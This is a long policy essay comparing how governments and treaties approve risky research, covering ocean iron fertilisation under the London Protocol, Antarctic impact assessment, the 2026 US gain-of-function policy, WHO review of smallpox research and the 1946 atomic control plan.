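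The government gave the Bundestag a different figure in a letter dated 26 February. It said the team had used 10 tonnes of iron sulphate, half the planned amount, because the layer of water to fertilise was thinner than expected. By then the second dose had been in the sea for about 12 days. Officials may have drafted the answer earlier, but the government still gave parliament an out-of-date figure for an experiment that it had approved and that was under intense public scrutiny. Officials also equated the 10 tonnes with 3 tonnes of iron, where Martin and colleagues give 2. *LOHAFEX Update* (2009), a bulletin from the campaign organisation ETC Group, gives 6 tonnes of iron sulphate.

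Over 39 days, chlorophyll and plankton growth in the fertilised patch roughly doubled, but no more carbon sank there than in the surrounding water. Martin and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of silicon. Diatoms, the algae that bloomed in most earlier experiments, need silicon to build their shells. Small animals also ate much of the material before it sank far. The result was useful but discouraging for anyone hoping to store carbon by fertilising this kind of water.

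The patch was difficult to monitor because it drifted and spread, the tracer gas escaped within about two weeks, and the first two marker buoys separated from the main part of the patch. The researchers could not be sure that the traps beneath the patch collected only material from it. The government had told parliament that the bloom would fade while the scientists were still there. Net growth fell back to about zero by day 30, but chlorophyll was still higher inside the patch than outside when the measurements ended. The results are consistent with the reviewers' forecast of a mild, local change, but do not establish how long it lasted.

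The Alfred Wegener Institute also helped to propose, run and monitor the experiment. Annex 5 would not have prevented this, since it requires monitoring but does not require the monitor to be independent.

### Nine acceptances out of 37

The amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of the Protocol's parties have accepted it, and then only for those that have. *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (Dixon, 2025) lists nine acceptances, when 37 of the 55 parties were needed. The nine were Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Three of them had accepted it in the previous year, and at that rate the remaining 28 acceptances would take more than nine years.

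Meanwhile the resolutions of 2008 and 2010 continue to apply. They are not binding, and the German government called the 2008 one a recommendation, but they are connected to a binding rule, the Protocol's restrictions on dumping. The parties agreed in 2010 that placing matter in the sea contrary to the treaty's aims should count as dumping. A state that gave a permit to a plainly commercial scheme might therefore breach the existing treaty. Each state judges for itself, at least at first, whether a scheme is contrary to those aims.

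The delay also makes it harder to deal with other techniques. Under the Protocol, a change to an annex normally takes effect 100 days after the parties adopt it, except for states that object. This rule would let the parties add a technique to Annex 4 quickly, but Annex 4 has no legal force until the whole amendment does. At the 2025 meeting, delegates were still debating whether they could change the amendment before it came into force.

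They were considering four techniques: adding alkaline materials to the sea, sinking seaweed or crop waste, putting reflective material on the sea surface, and brightening clouds over the ocean. The parties had already said in a statement, IMO's *LC 45 LP 18* (2023), that states should defer such activities unless they are legitimate scientific research. In 2025 they went no further than a work plan, which included a draft resolution and options for listing the techniques. Dixon reports that many countries were worried about private projects that sought carbon credits, some without permits.

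At their October 2026 meeting, the parties adopted assessment frameworks for research on ocean fertilisation, alkaline materials and the sinking of biomass, according to PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026). The frameworks give governments a way to assess these projects, but they do not add to Annex 4 or bring the amendment into force. They are also not a general licence for commercial projects, as La Prensa's *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina* (2026) notes. The parties want more research before they consider anything beyond the experimental stage.

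### Antarctica: a compulsory wait

The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty has been in force since 1998. It applies south of 60°S, so it did not cover LOHAFEX, which took place at 48°S. Its Annex I requires a state to assess every planned activity in advance, including research, and the depth of the assessment depends on the expected impact:

- If the impact will be less than "minor or transitory", as with a few snow samples, the state follows its own procedures and the work can start at once.
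- If the impact may be minor or transitory, as with a temporary field camp, the state prepares an *initial environmental evaluation*. This describes the activity, its alternatives and its likely effects.
- If the impact is likely to be greater, as with a new research station, the state prepares a *comprehensive environmental evaluation*.

Other countries get a say before the decision only at the comprehensive level. The state must publish a draft, send it to all parties and allow 90 days for comments. It must also send the draft to the treaty's Committee for Environmental Protection at least 120 days before the next annual meeting of the Antarctic Treaty states. It may not make a final decision until that meeting has had a chance to consider the draft.

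This requirement can delay a decision for at most 15 months after the state circulates the draft. A draft that just misses the deadline for one annual meeting can therefore wait for the next, but opponents cannot postpone the project indefinitely by asking for more discussion. The state must then address the comments in a final evaluation, which it circulates at least 60 days before work starts. The state itself decides whether to go ahead, based on the evaluation and "other relevant considerations".

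Russia's project to drill into Lake Vostok, which lies under nearly four kilometres of ice, went through this process. Other countries worried that the kerosene in the borehole would contaminate water that had been sealed off for a very long time, and asked for more information about the risk. Russia responded in a final evaluation years later, and its drillers reached the lake in February 2012. The process gave these countries time and a written reply, but no vote on the outcome.

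Article 7 of the Antarctic Protocol bans all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research, and a state cannot approve a banned activity whatever an evaluation concludes. As with ocean fertilisation, much depends on what counts as research, because a geologist who maps ore for a journal may drill the same holes as one who maps it for a mining company.

### When a state approves too readily

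If a local company applied to spread iron and described the project as research, a government hoping to build an industry around ocean carbon credits might accept the description, write a thin assessment and issue a permit. The amendment would require the government to publish the assessment and report it to the secretariat, so other states could see how weak it was. But the government could do this "at or shortly after the time the decision is made". LOHAFEX began the day after its approval, and the Alfred Wegener Institute expected to spread the iron in about 30 hours. If a project moved that fast, other states might not read the assessment until the iron was already in the water.

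Other states could then use the Protocol's dispute procedure, but a state can normally demand arbitration only after 12 months of other efforts have failed. The procedure might deter the government from approving a second project, but it would come too late to affect the first unless the company planned to add iron for years.

The same government would find it harder to rush through a new Antarctic station, because it would have to circulate a draft evaluation and wait. The easiest way to avoid this would be to classify the project as minor. The Antarctic Protocol does not define "minor" or "transitory", and the state chooses the level of assessment. For an initial evaluation, it would only have to include the project in a yearly list and supply the document on request. Another party could challenge the classification if it noticed it, since the Protocol provides for binding settlement of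 disputes about environmental assessment.

Under either treaty, a state can also lawfully approve an experiment carelessly, as long as it completes the required steps. No international body can refuse the project. In the LOHAFEX case, the resistance that delayed the experiment came largely from campaigners and another German ministry. The research ministry, whose job was to promote German research, could overrule that other ministry. Neither treaty requires the official who approves an experiment to be independent of its sponsors, and adding that requirement would probably do more good than adding more assessment criteria.

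The Antarctic rule on circulating drafts would also improve the London model. The LOHAFEX team spent almost four years preparing its research cruise, which was long enough to accommodate a fifteen-month wait. If Germany had circulated a draft assessment in 2007, other governments could have raised the question of coastal waters as soon as the moratorium appeared, and the ship need not have sailed any later.

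## Pathogen research: national review without agreed international limits

Governments have negotiated a detailed procedure for adding iron to the sea, but no treaty sets out how a government should assess a proposed experiment that would make a virus more contagious. Most of the control comes from national rules, even though a virus that escapes from one laboratory can kill people in countries that did not know about the experiment.

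The Biological Weapons Convention bans holding pathogens without a peaceful purpose, so it does not prohibit a university from making flu more contagious to prepare for a pandemic. The treaty sets no standard for *containment* (the sealed rooms, filtered air and protective clothing that keep an organism inside a laboratory) and does not list experiments that need approval.

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* in 2022. The framework covers laboratory safety, the security of stocks and the oversight of dual-use research, and it recommends steps to governments, funders, institutions and journals. Governments may ignore this advice. Research with live smallpox virus is a rare exception, because WHO does review it. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, an article written in 2022 while the American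 government was reviewing its rules, argued that the world still needed international guidelines and standards of conduct. It expressed hope that better American policy would influence other countries.

### How the American rules changed

The American rules date from a dispute over H5N1 bird flu, which has killed a large share of the people it has infected but has not spread easily between people. By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. The virologist Wain-Hobson recounts in *Caring, the problem within* that an American advisory board declined that December to recommend publishing Fouchier's paper, then changed its mind. Both studies came out in 2012, in *Nature* and *Science*, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. Because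 the board was reviewing finished work, it could delay publication of the method, but it was too late to decide whether anyone should make the virus.

The US government issued policies on dual-use research in 2012 and 2014, and guidance in 2017 on pathogens that could start a pandemic. A 2024 policy would have replaced them with a wider system that still relied heavily on lists. NIH explained that, for dual-use research, the policy would cover all pathogens in the highest risk group, most in the second-highest, and every organism and toxin on the federal list of *select agents*, whose possession the law already controls.

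The 2024 policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, but the day before, the White House ordered its science office to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The office took 441 days. Meanwhile, NIH dropped its plans for applying the 2024 policy and stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the older policies still applied to work that the 2024 policy would have covered.

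NIH also suspended existing projects. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports that NIH paused 40 in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026).

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The new policy, dated 20 July 2026, replaced all four earlier documents. It defines dangerous research mainly by its outcome. In the text that ASPR publishes, research must meet two conditions to count as dangerous gain-of-function research. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

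- making the agent's effects more harmful
- disrupting useful immunity to it, or weakening a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to useful drugs or preventive measures, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

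Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both conditions, whether at home or abroad, and the text provides no waiver.

The first condition excludes little. A "biological agent" includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, so bread mould counts, and a biologist who made the mould hardier would produce one of the seven outcomes. The second condition therefore has to separate pandemic viruses from bread mould, but it is loosely defined. It covers, for example, an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system cannot function properly. It can also cover trade losses and *information hazards*, meaning harm that follows from people learning something.

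A rule defined by outcome covers threats that nobody has discovered yet, as the chemical treaty's general purpose criterion does. But the new policy has no list like that treaty's schedules for biologists to check their work against. The separate select agent rules still apply.

A footnote to the first outcome adds the creation of *mirror organisms*. These would be microbes built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in natural life, and in theory they could threaten all living things. Nobody has made one, and 虎嗅网 reports that scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage. The footnote fits the outcome poorly, because the outcome is about making an existing agent more harmful. It also does not mention the steps that lead up to a mirror organism. A chemist who makes a single mirror-image protein for a drug has not created an organism, but it is less clear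 whether the footnote covers a team that makes the machinery a mirror cell would need.

### Review of borderline projects

The policy has a separate class for *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, which might produce one of the seven outcomes. If the consequences could be serious, funding depends on how likely the outcome is:

| Chance of one of the seven outcomes | Federal funding |
|---|---|
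| The project seeks or achieves it, or carries a substantial risk of it | Prohibited |
| Experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood" | Possible after independent review |
| Technically possible, but highly unlikely | Possible without that review |

The policy gives no numbers for any of these terms. If virologists thought an experiment had a 5% chance of producing a more transmissible virus, some might call that chance substantial and others merely non-trivial. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a legal briefing, advises institutions to adopt procedures they could later defend for making this distinction.

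The lead scientist first judges whether a project might fall into either class and attests to that judgement in writing. If so, the scientist and a university committee of at least five people analyse its risks and benefits. When an agency is interested in funding the project, the scientist and committee add a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. These go to a single national review body, which should normally respond within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency or for urgent national security work. The body can recommend a project only if the project falls outside the definition of dangerous research. The funding agency then decides whether to fund it.

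Members of the review body must have no conflicts of interest, so the body should be more independent than the German research ministry that approved LOHAFEX. But the agencies that fund the research also set up the body and make the final decision.

The policy contradicts itself about the risk plan. One passage allows potentially dangerous research after review, but the policy's definition of the plan excludes using it to allow such research. The drafters probably meant that the plan must change an experiment until the danger is gone. Read literally, though, the definition means that no plan could support the projects that require one.

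If approved work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. An institution or scientist that breaks the rules, even by failing to recognise an unexpected dangerous result, can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Applicants must also accept that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay them, so a false attestation could expose them to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act.

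Guidance from the funding agencies could clarify some of the policy's ambiguous wording. One section of the policy gives them 180 days to issue it, and another gives them 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, included NIH's 13 November guidance on ordering synthetic DNA but none on the policy. The school advised institutions to keep watching for it. The law firm Jones Day's (2026) summary of the policy, published on 17 November, also mentions no agency guidance.

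The guidance is probably late, unless the agencies are working to the 180-day limit, which falls on 16 January 2027. The projects that NIH paused in 2025 must wait for both the guidance and the review body. The order was better in 2024, when U.S. officials issued the *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) a year before the policy was due to start.

### Flu, tuberculosis and a computer design

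Suppose a team wants to repeat the ferret work with a current strain of H5N1. The team aims to make the virus more transmissible, and a bird flu that spread easily between people could overwhelm hospitals. The project therefore meets both conditions, so no agency may fund it and the review body cannot make an exception.

The team might argue that the benefits justify the experiment. In the interview *Marc Lipsitch on Playing Pandemic Roulette in the Lab*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a critic of such work, told Mounk that scientists hope to learn which genetic features make a flu virus dangerous, so that they can recognise a threatening strain in nature. A footnote in the policy calls for weighing the development of medical countermeasures against the possible harm, but it leaves unclear whether a large enough benefit can take a project out of the prohibited class. I would be surprised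 if reviewers accepted the argument from benefits for this experiment.

The answer is less clear if the team puts the same mutations into a weakened virus that cannot cause disease. An escape would harm nobody, but the results could show others which changes to make in the dangerous strain. Because an information hazard can count as a serious consequence, a strict reviewer could refuse the safer experiment for much the same reason as the original one.

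A laboratory might grow tuberculosis bacteria in the presence of a new drug to find out which mutations let them survive. Doctors need to know this before they rely on the drug. The scientists are deliberately looking for resistant bacteria, so the project seems to produce the third outcome on the list. It might not count while the drug is experimental, because the policy refers to "clinically or agriculturally useful" treatments, and an unproven drug may not be useful yet. The same experiment could become prohibited once the drug reached patients.

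Otherwise the decision depends on how serious the consequences could be. Critics of the pause on tuberculosis projects point out that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable, 虎嗅网 reports. If the bacteria resist one new drug but still respond to the standard ones, an escape would be serious for the people infected but would be unlikely to overwhelm a health system. A strain that already resisted most other drugs would be much more worrying. A reviewer could reasonably approve the first project and refuse the second, but a cautious reviewer could refuse both, because the wording requires only that serious consequences "could" follow.

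In the third project, a biologist uses AI software to design a virus that existing vaccines would not stop, but does not make anything in the lab. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. If the biologist later seeks funding to build the virus, the full rules apply. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy sets up a group of officials to monitor the use of AI in hazardous biology but does not ban it.

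This exemption seems inconsistent with the concern about information hazards. The ban does not cover a design file for a vaccine-resistant virus, but it could cover a laboratory experiment that produced the same knowledge. The distinction is partly reasonable, because an untested design may not work and a file cannot infect anyone. But it means the main check comes later, when somebody orders the DNA. According to Harvard Medical School, by July 2027 researchers with NIH funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy.

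### Too permissive or too restrictive

*Science* magazine reported the best-known reactions to the policy, and other outlets repeated them. In an extract published by the Society of Environmental Journalists under the title *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch warned that the policy's implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases.

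Neither Lipsitch nor Gronvall objects to oversight itself. When Zimmer and Mueller (2024) asked them about the previous policy for the *New York Times*, Lipsitch gave it an A minus and called it clearer than the older guidance, though he wanted more transparency. Gronvall was also broadly positive, but thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

The government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to justify whatever they might teach. NIH presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition of such work. Wain-Hobson (2026) quotes an article by NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, which compares the policy to Enrico Fermi's precautions before the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942. Fermi calculated the chance of blowing up Chicago before he went ahead, and Bhattacharya expects biologists to take the same care. The comparison makes the policy look better than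 it is, because Fermi could use physics to calculate the risk, while biologists have to guess whether a risk is "substantial" without a definition of the word.

Wain-Hobson defends the policy. He thinks scientists can anticipate the results of their experiments better than officials can, and that a class for uncertain cases is sensible because no list can cover everything. He also rejects the American Society for Microbiology's complaint that the categories are too broad, since most of them appeared in a 2004 report by a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink. But that committee wanted experts to review such experiments before they began, and a broad category does much less damage when it leads to a review rather than a ban.

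Broad categories also cover a common research method. Biologists often change a gene to find out what it does. Think Global Health describes a review of about 7,000 papers in which scientists added or removed functions in organisms, and argues that the technique is fundamental to many medical advances.

Gronvall's claim about the government's intentions is hard to establish, but the penalties could well have the chilling effect she describes. A scientist who wrongly declares a project safe risks five years without federal money, and one who declares it doubtful faces months of paperwork, so some will choose another subject. Lipsitch's worry about permissiveness is also plausible. Each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is safe, but the policy does not require any audits, so a careless or dishonest scientist might never be noticed.

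### Beyond the reach of American funding

With no international standard to apply, the United States uses its own. An agency may fund potentially threatening research abroad only if the foreign institution meets American safety and security standards. For countries, institutions and individuals of concern, US policy bans funding for all life-science research, including harmless work. A laboratory that has its own government's support and does not want American money can ignore these conditions.

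In the United States, a university that receives federal life-science funding must report privately funded work in either class every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop the dangerous projects. Laboratories without federal funding have no duties under the policy, although ignoring it may count against them if they later apply for such funding. Gerald Epstein, whose work influenced the earlier review framework, objected in Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic* (2024) that the risks "do not disappear merely because no government funds are involved". A footnote in the new policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law.

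The United States has no general biosafety law with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The select agent programme has legal force, but only for the agents on its list. The list includes H5N1 but not tuberculosis, so a privately funded laboratory could probably run the tuberculosis experiment without federal approval. Even the national containment guidelines apply only as a condition of funding. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them with guidelines that would cover all biohazards rather than only genetically altered material.

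Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since 2015, generally requires a licence to work with organisms that cause human disease. Applicants who plan to do research must explain how they will oversee it, including its dual-use risks. The flu and tuberculosis laboratories would both need licences, but the computer design would not, because it involves no pathogen. Because the Act applies regardless of who funds the work, it covers private laboratories that the American policy does not. However, its licences generally cover a laboratory's programme of work, and it has no equivalent of the American list of seven outcomes.

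A company could avoid the American funding ban by paying for the work itself, but it could avoid the Canadian licence only by moving the laboratory to another country. Neither step would break an international rule, provided the research had a peaceful purpose.

### The 2007 proposal for international review

In 2007 John Steinbruner, Elisa Harris and two colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed a system that would have closed much of this gap. *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* matched the level of review to the danger of the work. A local body would review projects of potential concern, a national body those of moderate concern, and an international body the few of extreme concern, such as experiments with an eradicated virus. Researchers and laboratories would need licences. Binding rules would cover universities, companies and government laboratories, including those working on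 biological defence.

Under this system, a university could not have approved the ferret experiments on its own, and a company could not have avoided review by funding them. The international body would also have gone further than the chemical or ocean treaties, which leave decisions on individual projects to states.

Governments do not appear to have negotiated over the proposal, so one can only infer why they did not adopt it. In 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States had rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that inspections could expose defence work and company secrets without detecting violations. A body that read research plans in advance would have increased the risk of exposure, because researchers would have had to disclose the most about the most dangerous projects.

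Many scientists also preferred to govern themselves. In June 2007 the American advisory board that later judged the flu papers recommended that the lead researcher make the first assessment of a project, and the 2026 policy still begins with that step. States would also have had to agree on which experiments belonged at each level, and even American officials and scientists have not yet agreed about tuberculosis.

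## Why leave the decision to the state: the arguments and the alternatives

Under the Maryland proposal of 2007, an international body would have decided on the most dangerous pathogen experiments. Governments have almost always kept such decisions for themselves. The argument for leaving these decisions to governments has four premises, each only partly true.

### The argument for national approval

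The first premise is that only states can license and punish. If a chemist works without permission, national police can enter the laboratory and a national court can fine him. If an international body refused a project, it would still need the host government to stop the work.

But the government with the power to stop a project may also be its sponsor, as Germany was with LOHAFEX. Japan's research whaling was a clearer case. Under the whaling convention, a state can issue special permits to kill whales for science, and it reports them to the International Whaling Commission, as Gupta and colleagues describe. Japan issued such permits to a programme its own government backed. Australia sued, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and told Japan to revoke them. By then the programme had run for more than eight years.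 Japan complied, then began a new research programme in 2015 and left the Commission in 2019.

A defender of national approval could reply that a state can remove this conflict of interest by giving the decision to an office that does not fund the work. An international reviewer would also have had to rely on Japan to recall its ships.

The second premise is that national officials know the laboratory and can decide faster than a council of states. An inspector who visits every year knows whether the staff follow the rules. But in a small country, the only virologist qualified to judge a proposal may be the one who wrote it. International bodies can also decide quickly. WHO approved a change to a smallpox experiment within two months of the meeting where scientists requested it, although its committee was overseeing only 12 projects at two laboratories.

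National approval also keeps sensitive details within the country. An application to test gas masks against a nerve agent may show how to make the agent and which masks fail, so it is safer if few people read it. But this secrecy can also hide a careless review. An authority can often publish the reasons for its decision without revealing the method, although for some pathogens even the reasons would help an attacker.

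Finally, governments accept limits more readily when they still decide which projects to approve. Britain could promise to hold no more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals without letting foreign officials choose between projects at Porton Down. This is probably the most important of the four premises, but leaving approval to the state does not guarantee agreement. The ocean fertilisation amendment leaves every permit decision to the state, yet too few governments have accepted it for it to take effect.

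A state might also relax its standards to attract laboratories and companies. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) concludes that nationally enforced standards are less viable when states compete in this way. The usual reply is that ground rules set a minimum that no state may go below. A minimum works for a quantity limit, but less well for a required assessment, which a state can carry out leniently.

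### When one state gains and the rest lose

Even a competent and honest national authority can approve too much high-risk research, because its own country gets most of the benefit but bears only part of the risk.

Suppose one of ten states is deciding whether to approve a virus experiment with a 1% chance of causing an outbreak. An outbreak would do 200 units of harm to each state, so the expected harm is 2 per state and 20 in total. The experiment is worth 10 to the host state and nothing to the others. The host approves it because it expects a net gain of 10 − 2 = 8. The other nine expect to lose 2 each, so the ten states together have an expected loss of 10.

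If *b* is the benefit to the host, *h* the total expected harm and *n* the number of states that share the harm equally, the host gains whenever *b* > *h*/*n*, but the states as a group gain only when *b* > *h*. In the example, *b* is 10, *h*/*n* is 2 and *h* is 20, so the host gains even though the group loses.

Now suppose all ten states host such an experiment. Each gains 10 and bears expected harm of 20, so each ends up at −10. A state that refused while the other nine went ahead would end up at −18. Every state therefore does better by approving, whatever the others do, but all of them would prefer that no state hosted one, which gives them a reason to agree on a common ban.

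Moving the decision to a council of states would not necessarily help. The table adds two more experiments with the same risk of an outbreak, and assumes that each state votes for its own interest:

| Experiment | Host | Each other state | All ten | Would the host approve? | Would a majority approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 10 to the host alone | +8 | −2 | −10 | Yes | No |
| Worth 30 to the host alone | +28 | −2 | +10 | Yes | No |
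| Worth 3 to every state, but costs the host 5 to run | −4 | +1 | +5 | No | Yes |

The host is wrong about the first and third experiments, and the majority is wrong about the second. A panel that had to count everyone's benefits and harms would get all three right if its estimates were good. Which benefits and harms reviewers have to count therefore matters at least as much as whether the reviewers are national or international.

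Making the host pay for harm abroad would also correct its incentives, so it would refuse the first experiment and approve the second. But a pandemic could easily cost more than the host could pay.

National approval also gives a bad project several chances, because a team that one country turned down could try another. If ten authorities each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving the same experiment, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

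### International review: live smallpox virus

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The only known stocks of *variola*, the virus that causes it, are at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk.

In a survey in the 1990s, 74 of the 79 countries that answered favoured destroying these stocks, one opposed it and four were undecided, according to WHO. In 1999 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, nevertheless let the two laboratories keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001). As that date approached, the Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* resolution extended the permission without setting a new deadline. In 2024 the Assembly again endorsed keeping the virus, and it plans another review by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory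 Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* page.

The two laboratories submit their proposals to this committee, whose members come from all of WHO's regions. The *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024) explains the Assembly's basic test, which is that research must have "public health benefit for humanity" and member states must have access to any resulting treatments or vaccines. The committee makes a recommendation and WHO decides. The committee reviews the progress of approved projects every year.

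WHO (2022) describes how this worked for an experiment on mice. CDC scientists had infected mice carrying human immune cells with variola and treated some of them with the drug tecovirimat. The treatment was fully effective only if it began on the day of infection. When it began later, about half the mice died, and all the untreated mice died. At the committee's meeting in November 2021, CDC asked to test a longer course of treatment or a different strain of mouse. The seven members who reviewed the written request all supported it, and WHO approved the request in December.

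Some requests have been more controversial. The committee once voted to let scientists add a fluorescent marker to the virus, which would speed up drug screening. According to Walgate's *Gene manipulation for variola?*, this would have been the first permitted genetic engineering of variola. The committee also recommended letting laboratories around the world work with fragments of up to 20% of the virus's genome. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* noted that WHO still had to approve these proposals.

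The committee is not fully independent of the laboratories it reviews. Its 15 members in 2021 included VECTOR's director general and a senior CDC official, and WHO was making the two laboratories' seats permanent. The committee had twice advised that scientists no longer needed live virus to develop vaccines or diagnostic tests. Yet in 2021 CDC used live virus three times for diagnostic work, and VECTOR used it in a vaccine study. The laboratories said they used it only at the last stage, after working with related viruses. The committee agreed to let every existing project continue.

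Campaigners had noticed this tendency a decade earlier. The People's Health Movement, a group of health organisations, complained in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that approved projects were increasing when a 2011 review implied that they should be falling towards zero. According to WHO, all the live-virus proposals that a scientific subcommittee approved for 2013–14 extended existing work. A reviewer that sees the same two applicants every year may find it hard to tell them to stop.

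WHO also inspects both sites every two years, and in 2023 it found that both met international safety and security standards. But two governments hold the virus. If one of them began an unapproved experiment, WHO could report it to the Assembly but could not seize the virus or prosecute anyone.

The American withdrawal from WHO has tested this arrangement. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced in January 2026 that the exit was complete, although CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* points out that WHO's rules require a departing state to settle its debts first. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine warned that the country no longer had a say in decisions about smallpox research and inspections of the Russian stockpile. WHO reports that its inspectors still visited the Atlanta repository from 27 April to 1 May 2026. The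 visit is encouraging, but it probably shows that the American government still found the inspections useful, not that WHO could have insisted on one.

Restricting live variola to two sites makes review manageable, because a third laboratory holding it would break the rule whatever its purpose. But at the 2021 meeting, a committee member described how a Swiss laboratory had rebuilt the virus that causes COVID-19 from synthetic DNA in about a week. If laboratories could do the same with variola, securing the two sites would no longer be enough.

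### International operation: the 1946 atomic plan

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how to control atomic energy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the most dangerous work itself. The State Department published the proposal as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

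The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235 of sufficient quality and quantity, and building the weapon. They considered other work safe when the people doing it could not contribute to a bomb even if they wanted to. Much of this work would use *denatured* fuel, with an added substance that makes it unsuitable for a bomb until somebody removes the substance.

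| Activity | Who could do it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Mining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium, research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | Illegal for everyone else |
| Power reactors with denatured fuel | States and companies | Licence, leased fuel, checks on design and frequent visits |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | States and private groups | Licence, leased fuel, approval of the design and occasional visits |
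| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Anyone | None on safety grounds |

The Authority would have owned the fuel even after leasing it out, and it could have refused to supply a reactor whose design it disliked. It would therefore have had more power over a research reactor than WHO has over a smallpox laboratory.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected a simpler plan in which states ran their own mines and plants and inspectors checked them. An inspector at a national uranium mine would have to work out where all the ore was going. If the Authority alone could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Under the chemical treaty's general purpose criterion, by contrast, legality depends on motive.

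The consultants also decided against giving the Authority a monopoly on everything, which they thought "would be hard to live under". States and companies could produce about half of all atomic power, and the rest would come from the Authority's own plants as a by-product of making fuel. The Authority would spread these plants among countries so that no state gained a military advantage from hosting them. The consultants estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from a licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

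The line between safe and dangerous depended heavily on denaturing, and the consultants admitted that new discoveries could shift that line. They wanted the Authority to do its own research on explosives so that it would learn of any such discoveries first. Doubts about denaturing arose almost immediately, and a group of scientists issued a clarification, which appears with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, because the public had misunderstood how much safety denaturing offered.

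Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Baruch Plan kept the Authority but added punishments for violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first, and it would not give up its veto. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

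The disagreement over the order of steps was probably enough to defeat the plan. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States still had the only bombs. The United States would have had to give up those bombs before it knew whether the controls worked. A better sequence might not have saved the plan, though, since Stalin may never have intended to accept foreign ownership of Soviet mines.

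Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments should again consider an international monopoly, this time for AI, because it would need less intrusive monitoring than checking national programmes would. They warn that it could erode national sovereignty. They also found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it, which suggests that a second attempt may fail.

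### Improving national decisions

States can also leave the decision where it is and change how the national authority makes it.

Independent reviewers can remedy the conflict of interest when a ministry judges a project it pays for, but they would not solve the problem in the ten-state example. An honest reviewer who counts only national costs and benefits would still find a gain of 8, so the law has to require reviewers to count harm in other countries too.

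A duty to consult, like the Antarctic one for major projects, gives those countries a chance to describe the harm themselves. Consultation can reveal a risk that the host overlooked, but it helps less when the host already understands the risk and accepts it because others will bear most of it.

If an authority publishes its reasons before the work starts, scientists can check them and other governments can compare them with earlier decisions. The judges in the Japanese whaling case relied on this kind of evidence when they compared the programme's stated aims with its design and results.

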